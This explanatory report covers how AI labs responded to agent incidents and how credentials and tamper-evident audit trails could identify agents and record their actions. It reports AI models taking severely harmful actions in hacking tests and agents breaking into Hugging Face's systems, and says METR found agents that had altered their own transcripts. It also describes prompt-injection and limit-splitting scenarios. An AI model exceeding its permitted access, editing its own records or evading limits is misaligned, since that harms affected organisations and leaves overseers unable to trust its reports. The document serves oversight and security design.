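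Newer models may behave better. Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents in simulation, including a hacking test that had no solution within its permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In simulations of the original Mythos 5 incident, the two newer models did harm only after correctly writing that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what those results imply for real systems.

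### What the laboratories changed

All three organisations restricted internet access. Anthropic's hacking tests now connect only to the model itself by default, and someone must verify this before each test. OpenAI bars high-risk workloads from reaching the live internet, whether directly or through another system, and offers some of them stored copies of web pages instead. Less risky research can still fetch live pages in approved cases. AISI still allows access because some tests need realistic conditions, but it now requires a reason each time it grants it.

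Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off as intended. The same cannot be said of the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI's sandboxes were already supposed to be isolated. OpenAI has therefore added a second, independent layer of network controls and now runs high-risk code in virtual machines.

The rules for stopping a run have changed more fundamentally. Anthropic's new classifier blocks a suspicious action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI staff who receive a severe alert must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI is also building software to end a test when nobody responds. Under the June 27 rules, the test continued unless somebody decided to stop it. A 30-minute limit would probably have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where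 the agents took nearly 13 hours to get from one server to administrator control of several groups of machines.

Anthropic also asks its outside testers to confirm that each task has a solution and to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts ("You do not have internet access"). If the connection turns out to be open, the instruction still makes sense, but the factual claim is false and may lead a model to doubt that anything it finds is real. These limits, like any guidance in a prompt, work only if the model complies.

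On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the breach. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still paused at the end of August.

Outside investigators now have a larger role. Anthropic's agreement with METR runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the incident dates and lets employees share confidential information, which is more access than METR had at OpenAI. But AISI also plans a review by METR, so the same organisation would be examining all three, each time by invitation. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

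Less has changed for affected parties. Hugging Face, whose breach ran from a Saturday to a Monday, has improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). In its August plan, OpenAI promises to clarify who decides on notifying affected parties, but it sets no deadline. OpenAI's security team had known about the Medicare breach for at least two weeks when the company published the plan, and Services Australia learned of the breach two weeks after that.

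## Credentials: how an outsider could know whose agent is acting

Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but not whose agent it was, because none of the credentials involved named OpenAI. An honest agent can be just as hard to identify. When the accounts agent asks the bank to pay 4,800 dollars, the company's sandbox, output filter and self-critique don't show the bank who sent the request.

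All three work inside the company's own systems, so the request looks the same to the bank whether or not the company uses any of them. The company could attach a note saying its filter had approved the payment, but a fraudster could attach the same note. The bank often cannot inspect the sandbox later either, because many sandboxes last only for a session.

### Borrowed logins and shared keys

The bank relies on the credential that comes with the request, and that credential often belongs to someone other than the agent. The simplest way to connect an agent to a service is to give it an employee's login. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) points out that every log then shows the employee's name for the agent's actions. If the clerk denies having made the payment, the bank cannot tell from its records whether she or the agent made it.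 This is hard to avoid with browser agents, because they click and type on the bank's website in the clerk's session.

A shared key, a secret string that works for any program that has it, reveals even less. The bank learns that some program with the company's key sent the request, but the same key might be in ten agents and a forgotten script. If the company cancels the key after a fraud, all of them stop working.

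Both practices seem to be common. In a 2026 survey by Gravitee, which sells software for managing connections between programs, 45.6 percent of organisations ran agents on shared keys, and only 21.9 percent treated agents as having identities of their own. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites these figures, along with the survey's finding that organisations reported 82 percent confidence in their ability to govern agents but on average monitored or secured only 47.1 percent of them. The figures are rough because the organisations were describing themselves to a company that sells a remedy. Counts from the services that receive agents' requests would be better evidence, but those services cannot tell which requests came from agents when the agents use borrowed logins.

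Some credentials don't identify anyone. MCP has allowed an agent's software to register itself with a server and receive an identifier automatically. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, warns that this creates many anonymous clients with no link to a developer or organisation. One remedy is for the software's maker to publish a description of the software at a web address the maker controls, so the server can at least check who controls the address.

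### Four tests

An institutionally bound credential is one that a named organisation issues for an agent, answers for and can revoke. A credential qualifies if it passes four tests:

1. A named organisation issued it and answers for what the agent does with it.
2. Outsiders can verify it without having to trust the agent.
3. The organisation can revoke it, and outsiders hear of this in time to refuse the next request.
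4. The identity behind it outlasts a single session and an update to the model.

The bank and the supplier would need an identifier that doesn't change with the session or the model, because the supplier may ask for its money three weeks after the payment, when the session is long over and the company may have switched to a newer model. They would also need revocations to reach the bank quickly, since one that arrives the next morning is too late to stop an agent that pays invoices all afternoon.

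The first test is partly legal. A signature can prove that the company issued the credential, but it does not oblige the company to cover a loss. Otsuka and colleagues found in April that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents, so the bank would have to rely on its contract with the company and on ordinary law.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, compares the main kinds of credential. OAuth is a standard that lets an application use part of a person's account without the password, and an OAuth token is proof of that permission. A workload certificate identifies a running program. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about its holder, like a digital professional licence, which the holder can show to anyone. The table applies the four tests to these three credentials and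 to borrowed logins and shared keys.

| Credential | Whom it identifies | Who can verify it | How the issuer revokes it | Whether the identity lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's login | The employee | The service that holds the account | By closing the login, which also locks out the employee | Yes, but it is the employee's |
| Shared key | The account holder | The service that issued it | By replacing it in every program | Yes, but many programs share it |
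| OAuth token | The user, and the agent if the issuer includes it | Services that trust the issuer | Varies, and some tokens simply expire | Only if it refers to a lasting identifier |
| Workload certificate | The running program | Systems that trust the company's internal issuer | By not renewing it | Only if each new certificate has the same name |
| Verifiable credential | Whomever the issuer describes | Anyone who trusts the issuer | By publishing a notice that others must check | Yes, if the issuer maintains it |

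No kind of credential passes every test automatically. Surapani and colleagues conclude that companies need to combine several, for example a workload certificate to identify the program and an OAuth token to show what it may do. Verifiable credentials come closest on their own, but nobody has settled who may vouch for an agent, or how quickly other companies would learn that a credential had been revoked.

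### A lasting identifier with short-lived permissions

The common security advice to use short-lived credentials seems to conflict with the fourth test, because the supplier needs an identity that is still meaningful after three weeks. The system that Oswal and Cadeddu describe, which their company is running in private pilots, issues credentials that expire within minutes. A stolen credential soon becomes useless, and the company can revoke an agent's access just by not renewing its credentials.

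An agent's identity can last longer than its permissions. An employee keeps one staff number for years but might sign out the key to the safe for ten minutes, and the sign-out sheet shows the staff number. Surapani and colleagues favour the same arrangement for agents, with a stable identity record and short-lived, narrow permissions that refer to it. PORTICO's expiring tokens are permissions of this kind.

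An agent needs a credential before it can request its first permission. If that credential also allowed the agent to act, it would become a master key, so Surapani and colleagues recommend that it prove only which program is running. A server then checks the user, the company's policy and the requested action before granting permission to act.

An agent can make many payments in just a few minutes. South suggests limiting a credential to a fixed number of uses. A token that works for only one payment limits the damage to that payment. Oswal and Cadeddu's system checks a kill switch before every action.

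A company also has to keep the identity record after it retires the agent. South recommends permanently removing a retired agent's identity from every connected system, so that no forgotten account remains for an attacker to use. Surapani and colleagues would instead mark the agent as retired and keep its record. A company can do both by deleting the agent's access everywhere but keeping its identifier, owner and dates of service. If it deletes everything, the supplier may ask about a payment made by an agent that no longer appears in any register.

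Promising a lasting identifier is also not enough, because the software may not implement the promise. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) shows that a record system can have a declared rule for which records refer to the same thing, yet consistently apply a different one. For example, the company might declare that an updated agent is still the same agent, while its software assigns a new identity with every version number.

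### The payment, from clerk to bank

Most of the standards needed to trace the accounts agent's payment already exist. Before any invoice arrives, the company registers the agent under a lasting identifier and records its tools, its limits and the manager responsible for it.

When the agent starts, it has to prove that it is the registered program. SPIRE, software that implements the SPIFFE standard for workload identity, inspects the running program from outside. It checks details such as the program's operating-system account and the fingerprint of its container image, then issues it a short-lived certificate. Another program on the same machine cannot get that certificate just by requesting it.

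A clerk then signs in and tells the agent to pay the month's invoices. If the agent reused the clerk's token, which South calls impersonation, the bank would see only the clerk. In OAuth token exchange, the agent instead sends the company's authorisation server both the clerk's token and its own credential. The server returns a new token with two fields, one identifying the clerk who granted the authority and one identifying the agent using it.

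The new token should allow less than the clerk can do herself. The server might make it valid for ten minutes and only for payments of up to 5,000 dollars each through one bank. Ordinary OAuth permissions are often much broader, such as permission to send email to anyone. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a token specify a single transaction, including the payee and the amount.

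If the accounts agent passes the payment to a second agent that deals with the bank, another exchange produces a token for this one payment. Each exchange in the delegation chain may narrow the permission but never widen it. Surapani and colleagues describe a case without that rule, in which a user asks an agent only to summarise invoices. One email contains text requesting a payment, and the agent hands the job to a finance agent without passing on the read-only restriction. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. A token narrowed to reading would have prevented this, because no later exchange could have widened it to allow payments. Narrowing would not help in the accounts example, because the clerk did ask for payments.

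The second agent signs its request to the bank with a private key, and the server has tied the token to that key, so anyone who copies the token from a log cannot use it without the key. The agents that broke into Hugging Face started with access tokens exposed on the internet, which this technique would probably have made useless to them. The OpenID Foundation's FAPI profile, a stricter version of OAuth for high-risk services such as bank transfers, already requires tokens tied to their holder.

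The bank checks the issuer's signature, the expiry time, the limit and the agent's key, so it knows which company's agent is asking, for which clerk and under what limit. Every check passes, but the account number came from the invoice, so the bank pays the fraudster. If the authorisation server copied the account number from the supplier's file into the token, the fraud would fail. This would have much the same effect as Hardy's capabilities.

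The server could also withhold the token until a manager approves the payment on her phone. An existing OpenID standard supports approvals on a separate device. Otsuka and colleagues object that human approval cannot keep up with autonomous agents. That is true of routine tool calls, but a company can still hold the few payments each day that go to a changed account.

### Where the chain breaks

South's main conclusion is that current methods work well for an agent using several tools inside one company, but much less well across companies. A SPIFFE certificate depends on control of the computers where the program runs. The bank cannot see the company's computers, so it must have agreed beforehand to trust the company's authorisation server. A bank and its business customer can include that agreement in their contract, but an agent that finds a new supplier online and tries to place an order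 the same day has no such agreement to rely on.

Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed protocol that could prove, at the third or fourth handover in a delegation chain, which person had authorised a particular agent to take a particular action. Companies also lack a common vocabulary for permissions, so a server cannot automatically check that a permission has become narrower when it passes from one company to another.

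Making delegation faster can make access harder to revoke. If each agent must ask the authorisation server for a narrower token, the chain is slower, but the server can refuse. Other token formats, such as macaroons, let an agent add restrictions to its own token and pass it on without contacting the server. The company may then not know which copies exist when it wants to cancel them. Standards for sending revocation notices to other companies' systems could help, but only where both sides have adopted them. For payments, the slower method seems better, because a short delay does little harm and the company may not be able to get the money back.

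### The state of the standards

Governments and large developers broadly agree that each agent should have a unique identifier that others can verify, and non-transferable credentials limited in scope and time. Singapore's cyber security agency advises organisations to keep a registry of trusted agents, and China's internet regulator has called for a central platform with details of each agent's developer and certification.

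The technical work is less advanced. In April, Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten protocols, drafts, laws and guidelines, and found that none covered an agent from registration to retirement. They rated only workload identity as ready for production, which identifies a program but doesn't determine what the program may do. Block, an American payments company, already uses workload identity with OAuth.

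AIMS, a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), would combine these methods for agents. The IETF develops many of the internet's technical standards, but AIMS was an individual submission without the standing of an agreed standard, and in April its security section was still unwritten. Web Bot Auth, another IETF proposal, lets an agent sign its web requests, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests in a similar way. These signatures identify the platform that runs the agent, so a shop could confirm that a request came from OpenAI's agent but not which customer the agent was shopping for.

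MCP uses OAuth to control access to a tool server, but South notes that MCP has no full standard for how that server identifies itself to the next service. If another company's MCP server sits between the agent and the bank, it may present its own key, in which case the bank will see only that company. Otsuka and colleagues found that an agent admitted to a server could use every tool on it without further checks, and that nothing linked a tool call to the approval behind it. An optional extension lets a company's identity system control which MCP tools its employees' agents can reach. That helps the company govern its agents but doesn't give the bank a delegation chain to check.

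The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on agent identity in February. In August, a NIST blog post, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), argued that agents need a strong identity foundation. Booth (2026) continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. In September, NIST (2026) also finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines advise federal agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens. These guidelines are final but concern tokens in general, while the work on agents is still at the stage of principles.

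Doug Cossa, an intelligence official, said in August that the US government also had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of its own AI agents, as reported in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### Valid credentials and wrong actions

A well-identified agent can still misuse authority it really has. Otsuka and colleagues stress that if a prompt injection takes over an agent mid-session, the agent's credentials stay valid. The agent becomes a confused deputy, using its own authority on the attacker's behalf.

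A credential cannot fix this, but it lets the bank refuse further requests from this one agent without blocking the company's other payments. The bank also knows which company to ask about the 4,800 dollars. With a shared key, the bank would have to block every program that uses the key, and the company might not know which program had made the payment.

### Agents that nobody registered

Strict identity rules may lead staff to use unregistered agents. If registration takes three weeks and a clerk needs help by Friday, she can run an assistant on her own login, and the bank will again see only her. Otsuka and colleagues argue that any requirement strict enough to keep out untrustworthy agents will also keep out legitimate ones whose owners lack the means to comply, and that those owners will find a way around it. This is plausible, but they don't measure how often it happens.

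Surapani and colleagues propose making registration easier than evasion by giving staff a quick way to register an agent and get narrow credentials for it. Oswal and Cadeddu say agents appear and vanish too quickly for a person to register each one, so their system issues credentials automatically, based on what it observes about the running program. They also propose looking for unregistered agents by comparing the company's code, its running programs and the credentials it has issued. A program that has a credential but appears nowhere in the code deserves attention. They have built this search as a separate tool but have not yet connected it to the running system or published results from their pilots.

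Enforcement also has drawbacks that could make evasion more tempting. In Oswal and Cadeddu's design, every action waits for a policy check, every agent needs a helper program for its identity, and the agents stop if the checking system fails. A clerk with invoices due that day may well use her own login instead.

Credentials also do little to identify agents whose operators want to stay anonymous. A bank can refuse any request without an acceptable credential, but a police website that invites tips from the public cannot reasonably require one from every visitor.

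### Privacy and small developers

An identifier lets a supplier trace a payment, but if the accounts agent presents the same one everywhere, the company's banks and suppliers could combine their records and work out much of its business. South suggests cryptographic methods that prove one fact, such as permission to make a payment, without revealing the agent's identity. But a supplier with a complaint needs that identity. As a compromise, the company could give the agent a different code for each outside organisation and keep a list linking the codes. The bank could then report a problem using the code it was given, and the company could look up the agent.

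Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, tested certificates that let an agent prove facts about itself without revealing its full list of tools. Checking the version with privacy features took 13.8 milliseconds, compared with about 0.1 for the basic version, but this delay is negligible for a payment. However, hiding a credential's contents does not hide when and where an agent used it. Otsuka and colleagues warn that a log of such checks would reveal how a company's agents behave, and that investigators need to link the events that privacy protection tries to keep separate.

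Small developers face a different obstacle, because a credential is only as useful as its issuer's reputation. A large company can run its own identity service and persuade banks to trust it, but a hobbyist or a five-person firm usually cannot. Otsuka and colleagues worry that agents would be sorted by their owners' resources instead of by how trustworthy the agents are. They propose requiring strong credentials only for high-risk actions, so that an agent reading public web pages would need little or nothing. The gap may be easier to close for payments than they suggest, because a small firm's bank has already verified the firm's identity and could issue the agent's credential itself. The bank would vouch only for who owns the agent, and the firm would still be responsible for what the agent does.

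### When the model or the tools change

An organisation that approves an agent approves a particular model with particular tools. If an agent approved to read a calendar later gains a payment tool, its old credential may still work, although nobody has approved the new combination. Surapani and colleagues recommend a new approval whenever an agent gains a tool or a tool's description changes.

Zhou enforces this with cryptography. The agent's certificate names its model and includes a hash of its complete list of tools and permissions. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the underlying data changes. Before granting access, a verifier calculates the hash of the agent's current list and compares it with the one in the certificate. If a tool has changed, the hashes differ, and the agent gets no access until a person or organisation reauthorises it. In Zhou's own tests with chains of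 5 to 20 agents, the whole system, which also includes interaction records, added less than 0.02 percent overhead. It detected all seven attack scenarios in real time with no false positives. Zhou chose the scenarios, so the detection result mainly shows that the mechanism works as designed.

The certificate has gaps. The hash covers the code of an open-source tool but only the public description of a closed-source one, so a supplier that changed closed-source code but not its description would leave the certificate valid. Instructions and documents are deliberately left out of the hash because they change with every task, so a fraudulent invoice does not affect it. Zhou also assumes that agents may be hostile but the organisations above them are not, so the bank still has to trust the company to supply an honest list of tools.

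Binding credentials to the model could conflict with the fourth test. One proposal that Otsuka and colleagues describe puts a hash of the model into the identity document, so that any change to the model voids the agent's identity. The supplier might then be complaining about an agent that formally no longer exists. It would be better for an update to void the agent's permissions but keep its identifier. Each certificate would then record the version that the company approved. But the company would have to reapprove the agent after every change, and MCP servers can change their tools often. If a manager has to approve dozens of small updates a week, approval fatigue is likely.

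## Audit trails: what an agent's records must contain and who should keep them

A valid credential shows the bank which company's agent requested the $4,800 payment. But it takes a record made at the time to show where the agent got the account number, which rule allowed the payment, and whether anyone approved it.

Most checks on an agent leave some record, but it isn't very useful. An output filter may store a score for each text, such as 0.03 for the payment request, without the invoice that would put it in context. A self-critique step stores the model's own account of its reasons. In their survey of how researchers record agents' actions, Wang and colleagues treat such accounts as the weakest kind of evidence, because a model may cite a document it did not use or act on one it never mentions. A sandbox can log system calls, which would show that a program sent data to the bank's address,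 but not why or on whose authority.

Logs of tool calls often have gaps too. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that replayed existing agents' logs and found that they rarely included approvals and never included times. The company that runs the agent usually keeps all of these logs.

### A sufficient record of one payment

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) says an auditor must be able to use an agent's records to reconstruct an action and its context, decide whether it complied with a stated policy, and trace who was responsible. The auditor must also be able to trust that nobody has altered the records. Eight fields would cover most of this for the accounts agent's payment.

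| Field | Entry for the payment | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The agent's lasting identifier and its approved version | Which agent acted? |
| Principal | The company, and the clerk who asked for the month's invoices to be paid | For whom? |
| Grant | A ten-minute token for payments of up to 5,000 dollars each | With what authority? |
| Inputs | The invoice email, labelled as outside material, as the source of the account number | On what basis? |
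| Policy decision | Allowed under version 12 of the payment rules, with no approval required | Which check let it through? |
| Exact arguments | 4,800 dollars, the supplier's name and the new account number | What did it ask the bank to do? |
| Result | Accepted, with the bank's reference number | What happened? |
| Time | The times of the request, the policy decision and the bank's reply | In what order? |

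The supplier could learn from this record that the account number came from an email and that the company had no rule requiring approval for a changed account. The record would not settle who owes the money. Shah and Kathrotia also distinguish tracing a technical fault from allocating legal responsibility.

Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant log entries contains, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent obeyed the rule, however many events it holds. For example, a company with millions of entries but no approval field cannot show from its log that a manager approved a particular payment. The version number of the rules also matters, because companies change their rules. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that an old entry is hard to interpret unless it refers to the definition in force at the time.

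The log must also include failed attempts. Suppose the agent tries to pay 9,600 dollars, the policy blocks the payment because it exceeds the 5,000-dollar limit, and the agent then makes two payments of 4,800 dollars. A log of successful calls would contain two ordinary payments. Only the blocked attempt suggests that the agent was working around the limit.

The inputs are the hardest field to fill in. The harness can record that the invoice was in the prompt when the model asked for the payment, but not that the invoice caused the request. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish links that software records directly from links that somebody infers later. Here the inference is easy, because ordinary code can match the account number in the payment to the one in the email. To find out whether the word "urgent" in the email led the agent to skip a check, an investigator would have to rerun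 the agent without that word and compare the results. A good record would mark such a conclusion as an inference.

Some causes of an agent's actions never appear in its tool calls. When a prompt grows too long, many harnesses replace the older parts with a summary. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which the summaries kept, on average, only 17 percent of the limits users had set. If the clerk had told the accounts agent to telephone suppliers about new bank details, a summary might drop that instruction, and a log of tool calls would include the payment but not the lost instruction.

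Shah and Kathrotia propose writing a record whenever the harness moves information, for example into the prompt, into a summary, into long-term memory or to another agent. They tested this on 240 simulated runs, half of which contained a planted fault. The full records traced the fault to the exact step in 98.3 percent of the faulty runs, compared with 16.7 percent for a log of tool calls alone. Without the fields that link each piece of text to its source, the figure fell to 48.3 percent. These results are probably close to a best case, since they planted the kinds of fault that their format was designed to capture. Still, the drop to 48.3 percent is good evidence that records should include sources.

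### How a hash chain exposes changes

A company could edit its records before showing them to the supplier. A hash chain makes such edits detectable because each entry's hash, or fingerprint, incorporates the hash of the entry before it. In this simplified chain, H is the function that calculates a hash, and the plus sign joins two pieces of text.

| Entry | Content | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent read an invoice with account number 7731 | h1 = H(entry 1) |
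| 2 | The policy allowed 4,800 dollars to account 7731, with no approval | h2 = H(h1 + entry 2) |
| 3 | The bank accepted the payment | h3 = H(h2 + entry 3) |

Suppose somebody at the company changes entry 2 to state that a manager approved the payment. Anyone who recalculates the hash of entry 2 will get a value different from h2. If the forger replaces h2 with the new value, h3 no longer matches, because it was calculated from the old h2.

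A forger who controls the whole log can also recalculate h3, so that the altered chain looks valid. The change can then be detected only if someone else has kept a copy of the original h3. The same is true if the forger deletes the last entry, because entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain on their own. A single hash kept by an outsider is therefore enough to reveal a change to any entry up to that point.

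A hash chain cannot reveal an event that the harness never logged. If the agent makes another payment through a browser session that the harness does not record, the log has no entry for it and all three hashes still match. Shah and Kathrotia list actions through unlogged routes among the problems their design leaves open. The company or its auditor can look for such payments by comparing the log with the bank's statement, as accountants have long done with human clerks. This works because the bank keeps its own record of payments, but there may be no second record of a file that the agent copied to a stranger.

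The chain also can't reveal that an entry was false when it was written. If the harness wrongly labels the invoice as coming from the supplier's file, checking the hashes will show only that nobody has changed the label since.

### What the measurements support

Nian and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that agents lack adequate records and could have better ones. They used a program to scan the source code of six well-known open-source agent projects for security flaws and reported 617 findings, 269 of them critical. Almost two thirds involved tools that don't check what the model sends them.

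These findings are weak evidence about record-keeping. A tool that fails to check its input may still log every call in full, and the scan did not directly measure whether the projects' logs were complete. Nian and colleagues call the findings a proxy, reasoning that a system with basic security flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but several of the six projects are research software, so we can infer little from them about the products companies buy.

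The evidence on speed is stronger. Aegis, a program built by members of the same group, checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record of the decision. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99 percent of calls. A user would not notice the delay, because a model usually needs at least a second to respond. Aegis also blocked all 48 test attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls.

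Most of the 8.3 milliseconds is probably spent checking the call and sending it to the checking program, not making the record. Shah and Kathrotia's software, which computes hashes and runs simple checks but does not scan for attacks, had median times of 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds. Delays may be longer on busy systems. Oswal and Cadeddu note that when many requests extend one signed chain, each has to wait for the one before it. Signing entries slightly later removes the queue but leaves a short period in which someone could alter an entry undetected.

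Aegis records which agent made the call but not the full delegation chain behind it, which is the information the supplier most needs. A second agent's payment might therefore have no link to the clerk who started the work.

Nian and colleagues also tested whether investigators can work out responsibility when the logs are missing. Their method adds a faint statistical pattern to each agent's choice of words, which somebody with the right key can later detect. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82 to 87 percent of the text to the correct agent. In a harsher test that removed all the agents' identifiers, it attributed only 22 to 24 percent correctly, compared with at most about 4 percent for other methods. Neither result would help the supplier much, because the method identifies which agent wrote a passage, not which one made a payment, and it works only if the operator added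 the pattern beforehand.

All three kinds of evidence depend on Nian and colleagues' own tools, so independent tests would be valuable. The group also has not fully audited a working system.

Wang and colleagues identified similar gaps when they reviewed 71 works. No benchmark they found tests an agent's records from the original evidence through to the final action and any repair, and the descriptions of the systems they compared did not report protecting records from later changes. They collected the works by following citations from 15 chosen ones, so they could easily have missed some. Tamper-evident logs appear to be rare in research on agents, but Shah and Kathrotia describe two systems that have them, one of which is Aegis.

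### Keeping the ledger out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own log can hide what it did, and METR found agents that had altered parts of their transcripts. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tests a design based on the old accounting rule that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive transaction. One component drafts actions, a second approves or refuses them, a third carries them out, and a fourth reviews the ledger on a schedule. The agent cannot write to the ledger, the rules or the code that applies them.

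Each approval covers one exact action and works only once. Jing added both limits after tests of an early version, in which two of seven actions that had changed after approval still ran and deleted a decoy file. The same precaution would matter for payments, because a manager's approval of "the supplier's invoice" offers little protection if the account number can change afterwards.

With all the controls in place, the success rate of 117 test attacks fell from 98.3 to 7.7 percent. The ledger did not cause this drop, and much of the final improvement came from the sandbox, without which the rate was 30.8 percent. The 7.7 percent figure comes from a simulation of the sandbox. In 66 usable tests of the real sandbox, five attacks (7.6 percent) had some effect, but the simulation had not predicted success for any of those five.

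The design refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1 percent), though with so few tasks the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 22 percent. The sandbox blocked all six because they would have written outside the agent's permitted folder or into the protected area, and the approval rules refused none of them. Protecting the ledger can therefore explain only part of the loss in usefulness, which Jing could probably reduce by matching the sandbox's limits to the approval rules.

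Jing's most useful finding for record-keeping is that the ledger lost records when several processes wrote to it at once, even though nobody had attacked it. When actions ran one at a time, the ledger captured every stage of each one. With two processes writing at once, 9.66 percent of the records disappeared without warning, and with eight the loss rose to 31.32 percent. A lock that admits one writer at a time reduced the loss to zero but made each write about 4.5 times slower. A company with several busy agents could lose a tenth of its evidence to simultaneous writes, and a hash chain might not reveal the loss, because a record that never reaches the file leaves no broken link.

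### Keeping it out of the operator's reach

Jing's design protects the ledger from the agent but leaves it under the company's control. Shah and Kathrotia likewise exclude operators who can rewrite the stored records from their analysis. Trusting the company is reasonable when it is investigating its own agent, but less so in a dispute with the supplier, where the company's own conduct is in question.

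A signed log is not independent evidence if the company holds the only copy and the signing keys. Nian and colleagues rank logs from level 0, which anyone with access can edit undetected, to level 3, in which signatures let an outsider verify the entries without relying on the original system. But Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that an operator with access to both the database and the signing keys could rewrite the history and sign it again. Only somebody with an earlier copy could prove the change.

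Oswal and Cadeddu's company runs the ledger as an outside vendor. Its customers can export their records and check them with a separate tool that doesn't contact the vendor. The export has to state the period it covers and whether anything is missing, because every entry in a partial log can pass verification. If the software can't determine whether the log is complete, it should report the log as incomplete.

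This lets the customer check the vendor, which is useful, but the supplier has to consider that the company running the agent pays the vendor, much as a business pays its auditor. The supplier would have more reason to trust a record if someone with a different interest also held part of it.

For payments, the bank is an obvious candidate. The company could keep the full record and send the bank its latest hash with each payment request. The hash would reveal nothing about the invoice, but in a later dispute the bank could use it to check whether the company's log had changed. Banks would have to accept and store an extra field. Shah and Kathrotia describe a system that can instead publish hashes on a public ledger, which does not depend on any one outsider's cooperation.

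The bank should also keep its own record of the token, the arguments and the result. Comparing the two records can expose omissions that neither party's hash chain would reveal. Hugging Face and OpenAI similarly identified the agents behind their breach by comparing evidence from both sides. Comparison is much easier when both records contain the same identifier for the agent.

### What EU law requires

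The European Union's AI Act sets logging rules only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires such systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor how it operates.

Article 12 leaves most of a log's contents open. Among high-risk systems, it lists minimum fields only for certain biometric identification systems, whose logs must cover the start and end of each use, the database searched, any input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. It does not mention hash chains or outside copies, and it gives affected outsiders no right to see the log.

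Under Article 19, as the EU adopted it in 2024, the provider, meaning the organisation that develops the system or markets it under its own name, must keep the logs it controls. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

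Keeping logs for the six-month minimum would be enough if a supplier complains after three weeks, but a company that then deletes them could lose evidence before anyone knows to look for it. Anthropic discovered the earliest of its 2026 incidents after about seven months.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment postponing them came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. According to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and assessing people's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

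The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as its reasons. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards meant to help providers of high-risk systems comply, and it covers quality management. Companies preparing for Article 12 therefore still lack an agreed standard for an adequate log.

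An ordinary accounts agent will probably remain outside these rules even after they apply. Annex III does not list paying a company's suppliers, and the route through regulated products covers AI that serves a safety purpose. The amendment excludes functions that only provide automation, convenience or efficiency. The Act also exempts most research and testing before a system reaches the market, so its logging rules would probably not have covered the test runs behind most of the serious 2026 incidents.

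The amendment also moves machinery out of the full high-risk regime. According to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements, including Article 19's duty on providers to keep logs, to the separate rules for machinery. Article 26 is not on the commentary's list, so the duties of companies that use the machines are less clear.

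### Privacy and volume

A complete audit trail is itself a risk. It may hold customers' details, confidential contracts and passwords in one place, which makes it a target for attackers. It may also conflict with data protection law, which generally requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it once they no longer need it.

Much of this conflict disappears if the company stores the text separately. The hash chain then contains only a hash of the invoice, while the invoice itself is kept in an encrypted store with its own access rules and deletion date, so deleting it does not break the chain. An ordinary hash would still give an account number little protection, because someone could hash every possible number and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend hashes that require a secret key.

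Separate storage does not fully remove the conflict. Wang and colleagues observe that limiting disclosure may remove the material a verifier needs to check. Once the company deletes the invoice, the chain still proves that a document existed, but nobody can read the account number in it unless someone kept a copy. The company therefore has to decide how long a dispute might reasonably take to arise and keep the relevant text for that long. Businesses already make this decision about paper invoices. The decision is harder for an agent that reads an employee's entire mailbox, most of which has nothing to do with payments.

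Volume is less of a problem for text than for screenshots. Shah and Kathrotia's records average 524 bytes. If a company's agents make 10,000 tool calls a day and each call produces five records, they generate about 26 megabytes a day, not counting the stored text. Screenshots from browser agents take up hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes per thousand records.

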